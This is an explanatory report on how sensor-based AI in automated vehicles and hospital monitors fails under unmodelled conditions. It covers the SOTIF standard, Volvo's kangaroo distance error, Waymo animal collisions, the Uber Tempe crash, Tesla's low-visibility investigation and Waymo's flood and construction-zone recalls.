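# Failures of sensor-based AI in automated vehicles and hospitals under conditions its designers did not model

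## How sensor-based AI depends on its surroundings

Sensor-based AI is software that turns measurements of the physical world into decisions, at least partly by using models that have learned from examples. Driverless taxis use it, as do some devices that track pulse, breathing and blood oxygen on hospital wards. These systems depend on their surroundings in a way that ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet, does not. Fog, for example, changes the picture a camera records.

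Designers make assumptions about the world in which the system will work. They write some of these down, build others in through their choice of training data, and make others that nobody notices until they turn out to be false. An unmodelled condition is a real circumstance that the design, the training data or the tests left out or represented wrongly, such as a flooded road or a patient unlike those in the trials. This report covers the effects of such conditions when they arise in ordinary use. It excludes deliberate attacks on sensors and networks, which are a separate field.

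### From measurement to action

Engineers can trace any decision by a sensor-based AI system along a sensor chain, the path from a physical quantity through the sensor, signal processing, learned model and decision rule to an action or an alarm. Every link in the chain depends on assumptions about the surroundings.

Waymo (2026), the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in American cities, describes the sensors in its sixth-generation system. Cameras record the colour and detail that the software needs to read traffic lights and signs. They need a clear lens, so Waymo fits cleaning systems because raindrops, grime and ice can spoil the view. Lidar builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from reflected laser beams. This depends on surfaces reflecting light in the usual way. Highly reflective signs do not, and Waymo redesigned its lidar partly to avoid distortion near them. Radar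 uses radio waves to measure distance and speed in any light and most weather, provided that the echo comes straight back from the object rather than by way of a metal barrier. Where the cameras' view is poor, Waymo relies on lidar and radar to fill the gap, which works as long as the same condition does not degrade all three sensors at once.

A learned model then detects objects and labels them as cars, cyclists, pedestrians and so on, relying on their resemblance to something in its training data. Tracking software links these detections over time and estimates where each object is heading, which depends on the object moving roughly as its kind usually does. Next, the planner chooses a path and a speed, relying on lanes, signals and traffic rules to determine who goes first. A police officer directing traffic by hand can overrule all of these. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls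 On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles at the end of November 2026, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Braking, the last and simplest step, still depends on the tyres gripping the road.

Nurses on general hospital wards check vital signs at intervals, commonly every four to eight hours. *Reliability of an all-in-one wearable sensor for continuous vital signs monitoring* cites studies in which such checks missed more than 80% of episodes of low oxygen or low blood pressure. These gaps have prompted interest in wireless sensors that patients wear. *The completeness, accuracy and impact on alerts, of wearable vital signs monitoring* describes sensors that record heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure almost continuously. The oxygen sensor shines light through the skin,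 so it needs steady contact and enough blood flow under it, which a cold or restless hand may not provide.

The readings travel from the sensor across the hospital's network. One commercial system, described in *Data availability and usability of a remote device for vital sign monitoring*, sends them directly into the patient's electronic record. This works only if the wireless signal reaches wherever the patient walks and each reading arrives promptly in the right person's file. A learned risk score may then combine the readings to estimate how likely the patient is to get worse. *Wearable Devices in Healthcare Beyond the One-Size-Fits All Paradigm* reports that some algorithms of this sort have predicted critical events up to 14 or 15 hours ahead. The estimate holds only for patients who resemble those in the data used to develop it. When the score crosses a threshold, an alarm sounds.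 The alarm helps only if staff have not already heard so many false ones that they discount it, and if a nurse is free to come.

It is not clear which of these links matters most in practice. The review *From perception to response* maps 32 studies of ward monitoring and finds good evidence that the devices detect abnormalities, but inconsistent evidence that patients do better as a result. The barriers it lists (alert burden, connectivity, fitting the device into the ward's work) suggest that the problem lies in the later links. *The completeness, accuracy and impact on alerts, of wearable vital signs monitoring* suggests that the readings themselves may also be inaccurate, which would be another partial explanation. Both explanations could be true, but a better sensor would fix only the inaccurate readings.

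### Failure with nothing broken

Engineers have long experience with faults such as a dead sensor, a cracked circuit board, or a programming error that makes the software depart from its specification. The ISO 26262 series of standards covers these faults in road vehicles and is based on the premise that a system would be safe if it did what its designers intended.

Many sensor-based systems can be hazardous without any fault. The International Organization for Standardization therefore published a companion standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), which addresses these hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Its central concept is the functional insufficiency, a design limit that can cause harm even though no part has broken. The limit may be in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included, or in technical performance, such as a sensor range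 that is too short. It leads to dangerous behaviour only when the system meets a particular circumstance in the world, called a triggering condition.

ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for the vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The functional insufficiency is the perception software's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign, on that stretch of road, look like a vehicle. A mechanic would find no faulty components, and the car would brake at the same sign even with an identical replacement camera. This terminology also fits hospital devices reasonably well. If an oxygen sensor misreads on a cold hand, the sensor has a functional insufficiency and the cold hand is the triggering condition.

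Harm can require several such coincidences. In another of ISO's examples, a highway assistant steers wrongly under one condition, and the camera that should detect an inattentive driver fails under another. Harm occurs only if both conditions are present at once and the driver is not looking. This helps explain how a serious limitation can stay hidden through years of apparently safe use.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, notes that a system can satisfy the requirements on faults and still be hazardous because it perceives its environment poorly. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from hands-off highway driving. The function should switch on only on suitable roads, but perception software can wrongly classify a road as suitable,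 and the driver then lets go of the wheel. The conventional fault analysis put this unintended activation in the lowest class, which carries no special safety requirements, on the ground that the driver remains responsible. The SOTIF analysis of the same function identified a hazard that could cause severe injury. The example shows that the two analyses can disagree about one function. It is a desk exercise by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, who assumed for the sake of the example that the remaining risk was too high, so it does not measure how often such errors happen.

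### The limits within which a system should work

Developers design a driving system to work only within its operational design domain (ODD), a set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, describe the ODD with a widely used six-layer model: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. They also point out that an ODD specifies where a system may drive but not what it must be able to do there. For example, "highways, in rain" doesn't specify how well the car must change lanes in the rain.

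The fallback, meaning what happens when a vehicle's driving system cannot continue safely, depends on whether a person is supervising. With driver assistance, the system steers, brakes or accelerates while a human must supervise and remains responsible. An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task within set limits, with no human driver watching. ISO's table of automation levels puts the boundary between levels 2 and 3, although a level 3 user must still be ready to take over. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance, despite its name, and Waymo's taxis have an ADS. A driverless taxi has to stop safely by itself or call on remote assistance, people at a distance who answer its queries without driving it.

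The rough hospital counterpart of the ODD is a medical device's intended use, meaning the patients, setting and purpose for which a regulator has authorised it. Authorisation to monitor resting adults, for example, does not cover newborns. A car's software can check some of its own limits as it drives, with the risk of error that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, whereas on a ward it is mostly the staff who judge whether a patient falls within the intended use.

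A system can stay within these limits and still receive data that differs from the data it was built or tested on. This difference, called distribution shift, can arise when a hospital buys another make of sensor or a city adopts new roadwork signs. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, distinguish two weaknesses that such a shift exposes: a model may react unpredictably to new events, or it may treat similar inputs inconsistently.

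*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) argues that less of this is peculiar to AI than people tend to assume. Developers cannot foresee every situation on an open road, whether they write the rules by hand or train a model. Learned models add more specific problems: their developers have to show that the training data represent the world, small changes in input can produce large changes in output, and engineers cannot readily inspect the reasons for a result. The argument seems right at least for the planning link, where a hand-written rule about flooded roads could be wrong just as easily as a learned one.

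### What testing should do to known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1. Tests confirm that behaviour stays safe. | Area 2. Tests measure the risk; design changes reduce it to an acceptable level. |
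| **Unknown** | Area 4. Harmless surprises join area 1 as testers find them. | Area 3. Testers search for these scenarios and estimate how likely the remaining ones are. |

Safety work concentrates on the hazardous scenarios. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that developers must evaluate known scenarios explicitly, while for unknown ones they need statistical evidence that the risk is low enough. For known hazards, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), engineers test the sensing, the planning algorithms and the complete vehicle against the scenarios they have identified. For unknown hazards, the recommended methods include exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. A hazardous scenario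 found this way moves from area 3 (unknown) to area 2 (known), where engineers can address it.

The size of each area in the picture represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk, as Reichenbächer and colleagues stress. One rare fatal scenario may matter more than a thousand that end in a scratched bumper. Nor can anyone measure area 3 directly, since developers can count the hazardous scenarios they have found but can't tell from that how many are left. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) observes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how large the hazardous set is.

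### Six failure modes

The failures fall into six modes. Four of the examples come from Waymo's account of a power cut and from the files of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

1. The measurement assumption breaks. A kangaroo in mid-hop appears farther away than it is to software that works out distance from the point where an animal meets the ground.
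2. The object or patient fits no learned category. Waymo's vehicles could drive at speed into freeway construction zones that the software had failed to recognise, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).
3. The system recognises the condition but responds wrongly. In April 2026 an empty Waymo vehicle detected potentially impassable flood water on a 40 mph road and carried on at reduced speed, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records.
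4. The system does not notice that its sensors are degraded. In the crashes reviewed for NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's camera-based driver assistance failed to detect impaired visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.
5. Many units fail together through a shared dependency. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, so many taxis asked remote staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights that a backlog built up and some blocked traffic, as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) recounts.
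6. One device disturbs another. The radio field of a tag reader, which hospitals use to keep track of equipment, can stop an infusion pump beside it.

The remedy depends on the mode of failure. A better camera would not have helped the vehicle at the flood, because detection had worked. More training pictures would not have shortened the queue in San Francisco, where the taxis already treated dark signals as four-way stops and got through more than 7,000 of them that day. The mode is not always clear, however. According to the construction-zone recall, the software failed to recognise the zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first would be a missing category and the second a wrong response, and an outsider cannot tell how often each occurred.

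The same difficulty affects most of the evidence. Field tests and collision reports describe real encounters, but usually without the data from inside the vehicle. Official files get closer to the cause but depend on what manufacturers record. In the Tesla investigation, NHTSA believed that gaps in the company's data could have led to under-reporting of crashes. Hospital incident reports exist only where somebody noticed a problem and wrote it down, so they can establish that a failure happens but are poor evidence of how often. Experiments can isolate a cause, but only under conditions the experimenters thought to try. Studies of systems in everyday use capture conditions nobody thought of, but make causes harder to separate. There is also a statistical limit to how much any number of uneventful miles or patients can prove about a rare event.

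## Animals on the road: field tests and collisions

Animals vary more in size, shape and movement than most things a driving system must recognise, and they do not follow the rules that help a planner predict what people will do. The best-known early failure was in Australia, where Volvo's engineers found that their software made errors whenever a kangaroo was off the ground.

### Volvo and the kangaroo

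Volvo's animal detection system used a camera and radar to warn the driver of an animal ahead or brake automatically. Before the system launched, CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection* reported that the first version would not help drivers avoid kangaroos. Martin Magnusson, a senior safety engineer at Volvo, said it focused on larger animals such as moose and cows, which do the most harm to people in the car. Volvo planned to test later versions in Australia.

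That work began in 2015, when Volvo Cars announced that a team was filming kangaroos at Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve, near Canberra, to develop a system that would detect them at highway speeds and brake. The company cited more than 20,000 kangaroo strikes a year on Australian roads, costing over A$75 million in insurance claims. Magnusson said the engineers needed to test on real kangaroos because they are smaller than moose and behave more erratically. Volvo therefore knew that its system could not yet cope with kangaroos, but apparently did not know how it would fail.

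In June 2017 David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, described the failure to the broadcaster ABC. He said that when a kangaroo is in the air "it actually looks like it's further away", and when it lands it looks closer. Matthews (2017) gives a fuller version of Pickett's remarks and adds that the technology used the ground as its reference point. This weakness had not shown up with moose, The Drive points out, because they stay roughly level with the surface they walk on, so more tests with moose would not have exposed it.

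Press reports blurred the distinction between driver assistance and self-driving cars. Despite its headline, the BBC's *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos* described Large Animal Detection in the 2017 S90 and XC90, which were ordinary cars with driver assistance. The Truth About Cars' *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future* (2017) linked the finding to Volvo's trials of self-driving XC90s, which reached Australia in late 2015. The distance error emerged in testing with kangaroos. It is unclear whether the production software made the same error, or whether Volvo ever sold a version that could handle kangaroos.

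Kevin McCann, then managing director of Volvo Australia, regarded the finding as ordinary development. He said any company working on autonomous cars would have to do the same work, according to The Verge Today's *Volvo self driving cars trouble recognizing kangaroos*. This defence seems fair, because local trials exist to find such gaps. In the terms of ISO 21448, Volvo's trials moved a hazardous scenario from unknown to known. Volvo had also said in advance that the first version would not work for kangaroos. The defence would be much weaker for a company that learned about the gap from its customers.

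### The geometry of a hop

A simplified reconstruction shows how large the error could be. It assumes a single camera and a flat road, whereas Volvo's system also had radar.

One camera image gives the direction of an object but not its distance. Software can work out the distance by assuming that the object's lowest visible point touches the ground. It extends the line of sight from the camera through that point until the line meets the road, and takes the distance to that spot. Suppose the camera is at height H, and the animal is at a true distance d with its feet at height h. The line of sight drops by H − h on its way to the animal's feet, and must drop by H to reach the road. By similar triangles:

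estimated distance = d × H / (H − h)

For an animal standing on the road, h is zero and the distance estimate is correct. If the camera is 1.4 m above the road and a kangaroo 30 m away is 0.5 m off the ground, the estimated distance is 30 × 1.4 / 0.9, or about 47 m. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) would reach the animal in 1.5 seconds, but the time calculated from the estimate would be 2.3 seconds.

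The error grows quickly with the height of the hop. At 0.2 m the estimate is only 17% too long, but as the feet approach the height of the camera, the estimate tends to infinity because the line of sight becomes nearly parallel to the road. A higher camera reduces the error. With a truck's camera at 2.5 m, the same half-metre hop at 30 m would give an estimate of about 38 m.

The changes in the estimated distance over time may be worse than the error at any one moment. A kangaroo takes about 0.32 seconds to rise half a metre in a hop, and the same time to fall back. If it is crossing the road and reaches the top of its hop when the car is 30 m away, it took off when the car was about 36 m away. As it rises, the estimated distance grows from 36 m to 47 m, so the animal seems to be moving quickly away from the car. As it falls, the estimate drops from 47 m to the true distance of just under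 24 m. This fits The Drive's description of an animal that seems to approach and retreat rapidly. Tracking software designed for smooth movement might well discard such a track as noise.

An emergency brake that waits until the last moment could act too late to stop the car. A car braking at 8 m/s², roughly the limit on a dry road, needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. If it braked with the kangaroo 30 m ahead, it would stop in time. If the software relied on the 47 m estimate and braked only when the animal landed, the car would have less than 24 m left and would still be moving at nearly 5 m/s when it reached the animal's position.

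Lidar avoids this particular error. It calculates distance from the time between sending a light pulse and receiving its reflection (*Knowledge Graphs as World Models for Semantic Material-Aware Obstacle Handling*, 2025). A pulse returns from 30 m in about 200 nanoseconds whether or not the animal's feet are on the ground. Radar also measures distance without reference to the road.

It is therefore puzzling that a system with radar had this problem. Volvo Cars said the radar detected moving objects, while the camera determined their direction and helped the computer decide what to do. If the system braked only when both sensors agreed, a wrong estimate from the camera could have prevented braking, but this is a guess.

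Even with accurate ranging, the system must still recognize the animal, and Pickett noted that a kangaroo has a different shape when it is sitting, standing or moving. The planner must also predict where the animal will be when the car arrives, which is difficult because a kangaroo can change direction with each hop.

### A cat, two dogs and a duck

Waymo's vehicles and those of Avride, a company testing self-driving cars in Austin, Texas, carry lidar, so the kangaroo error is unlikely to explain their collisions with animals.

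On 27 October 2025 a Waymo taxi in San Francisco's Mission District killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner shop. Waymo first said the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Mission Local (2025), a local news site, later obtained footage from the shop's cameras showing that the cat was under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds. A woman crouched beside the car to get the cat away. She stepped back, and within seconds the car drove off over the cat. Waymo said it had not mentioned the woman because it did not want her to feel blamed.

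Waymo had given a fuller account in a crash report filed with NHTSA (2025) in November, before the footage appeared. According to the report, the cat sat partly under the front right corner of the taxi while passengers boarded. A pedestrian appeared to reach for it, and it moved farther under the vehicle. The pedestrian stepped back, the taxi pulled away, and its rear right tyre hit the cat at 5 mph. This account matches the footage much better than "darted" does. However, Waymo did not separate what the driving software recognised at the time from what its staff could reconstruct afterwards, so the report does not show whether the software ever detected the cat.

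Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, told Mission Local that the vehicles lack "object permanence" and have no memory of anything that goes underneath them. That seems too sweeping, because tracking software is designed to link observations over time. *The Death of KitKat*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, says more cautiously that the vehicle's sensors cannot detect what is beneath it, so the software infers what is there from earlier observations, sometimes wrongly. It compares the case with an October 2023 accident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about six metres because it failed to detect that she was pinned underneath.

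A sensor under the car might have helped, and so might software that better interpreted the woman's behaviour. A driver who sees someone reaching under a stationary car has good reason to wait, even without seeing the cat. Software that tracks pedestrians only to avoid hitting them would not keep the car waiting for her once she had stepped back.

Neither statement quoted in Mission Local mentions a change to the vehicles, and the Changing Lanes article says that Waymo had apparently announced no under-vehicle sensors since the Cruise accident. Waymo did publish more about how its driving model works. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, attributes this partly to the incidents with pets.

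In the second incident, on 30 November, a Waymo carrying a family hit a small, unleashed dog in another part of the city. Waymo reported to NHTSA (2025) that the dog was in the vehicle's lane and that contact was at the front right, at 20 mph. Waymo did not say whether the vehicle had detected the dog or braked. The company told Mission Local that it was "dedicated to learning from this situation", but did not name a change. According to KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*, the city's animal agency had heard that a vet put the dog down but could not confirm it.

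A June 2026 report on another dog is more informative. Waymo told NHTSA (2026) that the dog came out between two parked cars and that the taxi began to slow and steer left "to yield to the dog". The dog kept crossing and hit the front right side of the vehicle, which was travelling at 16 mph. The system evidently detected something and responded. The parked cars may have hidden the dog until it was too late to avoid it, or the software may have predicted the dog's path badly. Better detection of dogs in plain view would probably not have prevented the collision.

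A duck died near a park lake in Austin on 31 March 2026. Avride's report to NHTSA (2026) states that the duck was lying in the road and that the car, in autonomous mode, "proceeded straight ahead" at 15 mph. A resident quoted in Landymore's *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (2026) wrote that the car "didn't slow down or hesitate at all". The resident also accused it of running a stop sign, which the company denied, citing the vehicle's data (Axios, *Residents say self-driving car killed duck in Mueller*, 2026).

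Avride excluded some streets near the lake from testing and gave its safety staff additional guidance. FOX 7 Austin's *Mueller residents upset after self-driving car runs over, kills duck* reports that the company said it was also evaluating technical solutions. Guessing Headlights' *An Autonomous Vehicle Killed a Beloved Duck in Austin* adds that Avride replayed the scene several times in simulation. The company must therefore have a good idea of what its software perceived, but it does not say in these statements. The sensors may have missed the duck, or the software may have detected it and classed it as something harmless to drive over, such as litter. Each problem would need a different repair, and excluding streets near one lake fixes neither.

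A safety operator was in the driver's seat but did not prevent the collision. The operator may not have seen the duck or may have expected the car to stop. In either case, a supervisor is a weak safeguard against hitting an animal that small.

### Teaching and testing animal detection

Labelled pictures of animals in traffic are scarce. *Computer Vision for a Camel-Vehicle Collision Mitigation System* (2023) describes earlier researchers who wanted to warn drivers about kangaroos and had to generate their images with simulation software and game engines. The shortage seems to persist. *Synthetic Thermal Image Generation for Real-Time Animal Detection Under Low-Visibility Conditions* (2026) converts 514 ordinary photographs of wildlife into simulated thermal images and uses them to train detectors small enough to run in a vehicle.

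Thermal cameras attract this interest because they record body heat and so need no light. Arbez and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the thermal-sensor maker Lynred, argue in *Descriptor* that thermal sensing outperforms human sight and ordinary cameras at night and in fog. Their driving dataset contains 4,000 pairs of thermal and visible images from around Grenoble, including rural and mountain roads. However, the strength they highlight is pedestrian detection, and a model that detects upright people well may still do badly on low, four-legged animals.

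The largest of these collections devoted to animals comes from *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles* (2025). The researchers drove around a neighbourhood in the mountains of North Carolina at dawn and dusk, when deer are most active, and recorded about 40,000 thermal images in four days. The weather ranged from clear to heavy rain and dense fog. But all the images come from one place and about one week in spring, at temperatures between 45 and 65°F (7 to 18°C), and the researchers drove relatively slowly. A warm animal stands out against cool surroundings, so a hot evening would be a harder test. Successive images from a slow car also tend to show the same deer, so the 40,000 images represent far fewer separate encounters.

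These studies test research detectors rather than the vehicles that carry passengers, for which the public has mostly the companies' own claims. *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash* (Price, 2026) reports that Musk made the remark in October 2026 while promoting a Tesla robotaxi update designed to detect animals in difficult conditions at night. To compare the two companies, an outsider would need detection rates by species, size and light level, measured the same way on both fleets.

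### Counting animal strikes

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, but the counts in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), a review by one of its analysts, do not separate animals from pedestrians. The review covers reports from July 2021 to June 2025. Of 1,437 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, 21 (about 1.5%) were forward impacts with "pedestrian / animal", so the number involving animals could be anything up to 21.

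Counts also depend on how people fill in the forms. In August 2024, a Waymo car travelling at 12 mph struck a dog, and Waymo amended its report to NHTSA (2024) to record that the collision was with an animal. Waymo's release notes for its safety data (2025) list this crash among three involving small animals in which the company judged that the vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Hitting a 10 kg dog at 12 mph would slow a two-tonne car by only about a twentieth of 1 mph, so a severity measure based on the change in the vehicle's speed will rate almost any collision with a pet as trivial.

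State records have other gaps. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, found no report of the cat or the November dog in the files of California's Department of Motor Vehicles, though the files included reports of one Waymo hitting a raccoon and another running over a vacuum cleaner. Waymo said this was because the state required crash reports only for testing, and most of the company's driving there was commercial. Both pets appear in the federal database. The Frisc suggests that nobody might have known about the cat if bystanders had not seen it die.

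By the start of December 2025, NHTSA had recorded at least 14 animal collisions involving Waymo vehicles since 2021. Waymo was then citing 127 million driverless miles, which gives a rate of about one collision per nine million miles. The two figures do not cover exactly the same period. The true rate is probably higher, because a car can hit a small animal without anyone noticing.

The figures for human drivers are no better. San Francisco does not count the animals killed by cars, but its animal agency estimates that there are hundreds a year, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The agency's cooler held 12 cats that week, all thought to have been killed recently by cars. Few of those drivers probably filed a report. Waymo's vehicles have fewer crashes overall than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026),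 but that study covers the kinds of crashes people typically report to the police, which exclude most collisions that kill cats. These data can't show whether robotaxis kill more or fewer animals per mile than human drivers do.

The individual reports are still useful. One well-described case is enough to show that a car can drive off and run over an animal that went underneath it in plain view of bystanders, and engineers can work on that problem without knowing how often it happens.

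### Braking for small animals

Stopping for every animal would also create risks. A driver following closely may run into a car that brakes hard for a squirrel. A system set to react to smaller objects will also do more phantom braking, which is braking for things that are not there. California planned to make companies report phantom braking that leads to rear-end collisions, according to The Frisc.

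In Wiacek's data, rear-end crashes were the most common type, at 31%, and the automated vehicle was the one struck in 97% of them. When a driverless vehicle was struck with its system engaged, it had already stopped in 78% of cases and was slowing down in only 9%. Sudden braking therefore explains few of these crashes at present, but the figures don't indicate what would happen if the cars braked for far more animals than they do now.

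The objection is strongest on a fast road with traffic close behind. It is weak in the cat's case, because the taxi was already parked and only had to wait. At 15 mph, the speed in the duck case, a car braking gently at 3 m/s² would stop in under 8 m, which gives a following driver a reasonable chance to react.

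## Recalls and investigations of automated vehicles

Companies' short reports on animal collisions rarely show what the driving software perceived. Official investigations and recall files often show more, and two US agencies publish most of them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. NHTSA looks for safety defects, first in a preliminary evaluation and then, if it is still concerned, in an engineering analysis. It also publishes the reports manufacturers must file when they recall a product. Recalling a driverless taxi usually means updating its software or restricting where it drives, so the car may never visit a workshop.

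### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. The NTSB used the car's stored data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash and published its report in 2019.

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 m away and the car had ample room to stop. The software labelled her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and kept switching between these labels and "bicycle". It predicted an object's path from its label and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. As a result, although several seconds of measurements showed a person moving steadily across the road, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still or following a lane.

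Uber's automated driving system never labelled the woman the car struck as a pedestrian. Even the correct label might not have prevented the crash, because the system's design did not account for people who walk across the road outside a marked crossing.

The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay so that the car would not brake violently for false alarms. The company had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking. The impact speed was 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² as soon as the software detected the danger would have reduced it to about 15 mph.

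The safety operator was watching a television programme on a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. When engineers replayed the sensor data through the new version, it began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This result is encouraging, but it was an easy test because engineers had studied the crash for months. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit in December 2020, before the new software had been tested much on the road.

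### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), covering an estimated 2.4 million cars. It followed four crashes in which a Tesla with the system engaged entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, the agency had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis.

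In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. At the same time, it introduced degradation detection, a function meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in which this function failed to detect the loss of visibility or warned the driver too late to react. In each crash, the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A driver has little reason to suspect these failures while the car steers normally and shows no alert.

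In 2024 NHTSA was investigating whether the system reacted appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026 the alleged defect was that the system failed to detect when its cameras were degraded and warn the driver. The change makes sense because any camera has trouble in fog, but a supervising driver can take over if warned early enough.

Tesla started work on an update to the function on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's later analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This does not mean that it would have prevented those three, and it suggests that the other six would have happened anyway. Tesla has also announced a technique called direct photon counting, which it says eliminates the effect of glare. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had it. Even if it works as described, fog and dust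 scatter light before it reaches the lens, and software cannot fully recover the lost detail.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, contains 24 numbered requests. In several, NHTSA tries to locate the failure in the sensor chain. For each visibility condition, it asks how much time passes between the view becoming obscured and the system recognizing this, between recognition and the alert, and between the alert and the system switching off. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, and it requests everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

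Tesla must also list the changes it made to reduce unnecessary slowing in poor visibility and say whether they affected the detection of real hazards. Uber made the same compromise between avoiding false braking and responding to real hazards with its one-second delay. Such a compromise could plausibly explain late warnings, though the letter does not establish that Tesla made it. NHTSA also asks whether various public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026.

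### Flooded roads

In April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi detected flood water and slowed, but drove into it. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo described the defect as vehicles slowing but not stopping when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable on a higher-speed road. Slowing is a sensible response to a puddle, but cameras and lidar can detect the surface of water and generally not its depth, so a planner needs a rule for water that could be either shallow or deep.

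Waymo at first restricted driving instead of supplying such a rule. The restrictions, made on the day of the incident through weather controls and map changes, applied at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. In ISO's terms, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain but left the functional insufficiency in place. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it reminded Waymo that it still had to file a description of the final remedy.

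Restrictions of this kind depend on predicting where water will collect. Heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November 2026, and Waymo paused its service there at about 11 a.m. By then one of its taxis was blocking traffic at a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere in the city, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance.

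A forecast and a smaller fleet were not enough to prevent every incident during the storm. The incidents do not prove that the April remedy failed, because it was for higher-speed roads and these were city streets. It is also unclear whether the two cars detected the water.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo tried several times to make its vehicles handle freeway construction, but had not succeeded by the end of November 2026. The first incidents were in Phoenix, where one vehicle on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures.

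On 18 May seven Waymo vehicles in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. According to its filing with NHTSA, the new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards and slowed down when the vehicle might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and let remote assistance do more if a vehicle entered one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

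Waymo's robotaxis continued to enter closed lanes. Rivers reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. A day later, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were running a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked its way. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a rolling roadblock, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that crews can clear something from the road ahead. Hogan had never heard of the manoeuvre before moving to California, but still slowed down and stayed behind the police car. A rolling roadblock has no cones or closure signs, so software trained to recognise them would not help.

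California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo halted freeway trips nationwide on 18 November and filed a second recall on closed lanes. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo had no final remedy and reported no collisions or injuries from these events. Rivers, citing the recall documents, says the recall covered 4,488 vehicles. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press figure of 3,871, which matches the figure for the earlier recall and probably comes from it.

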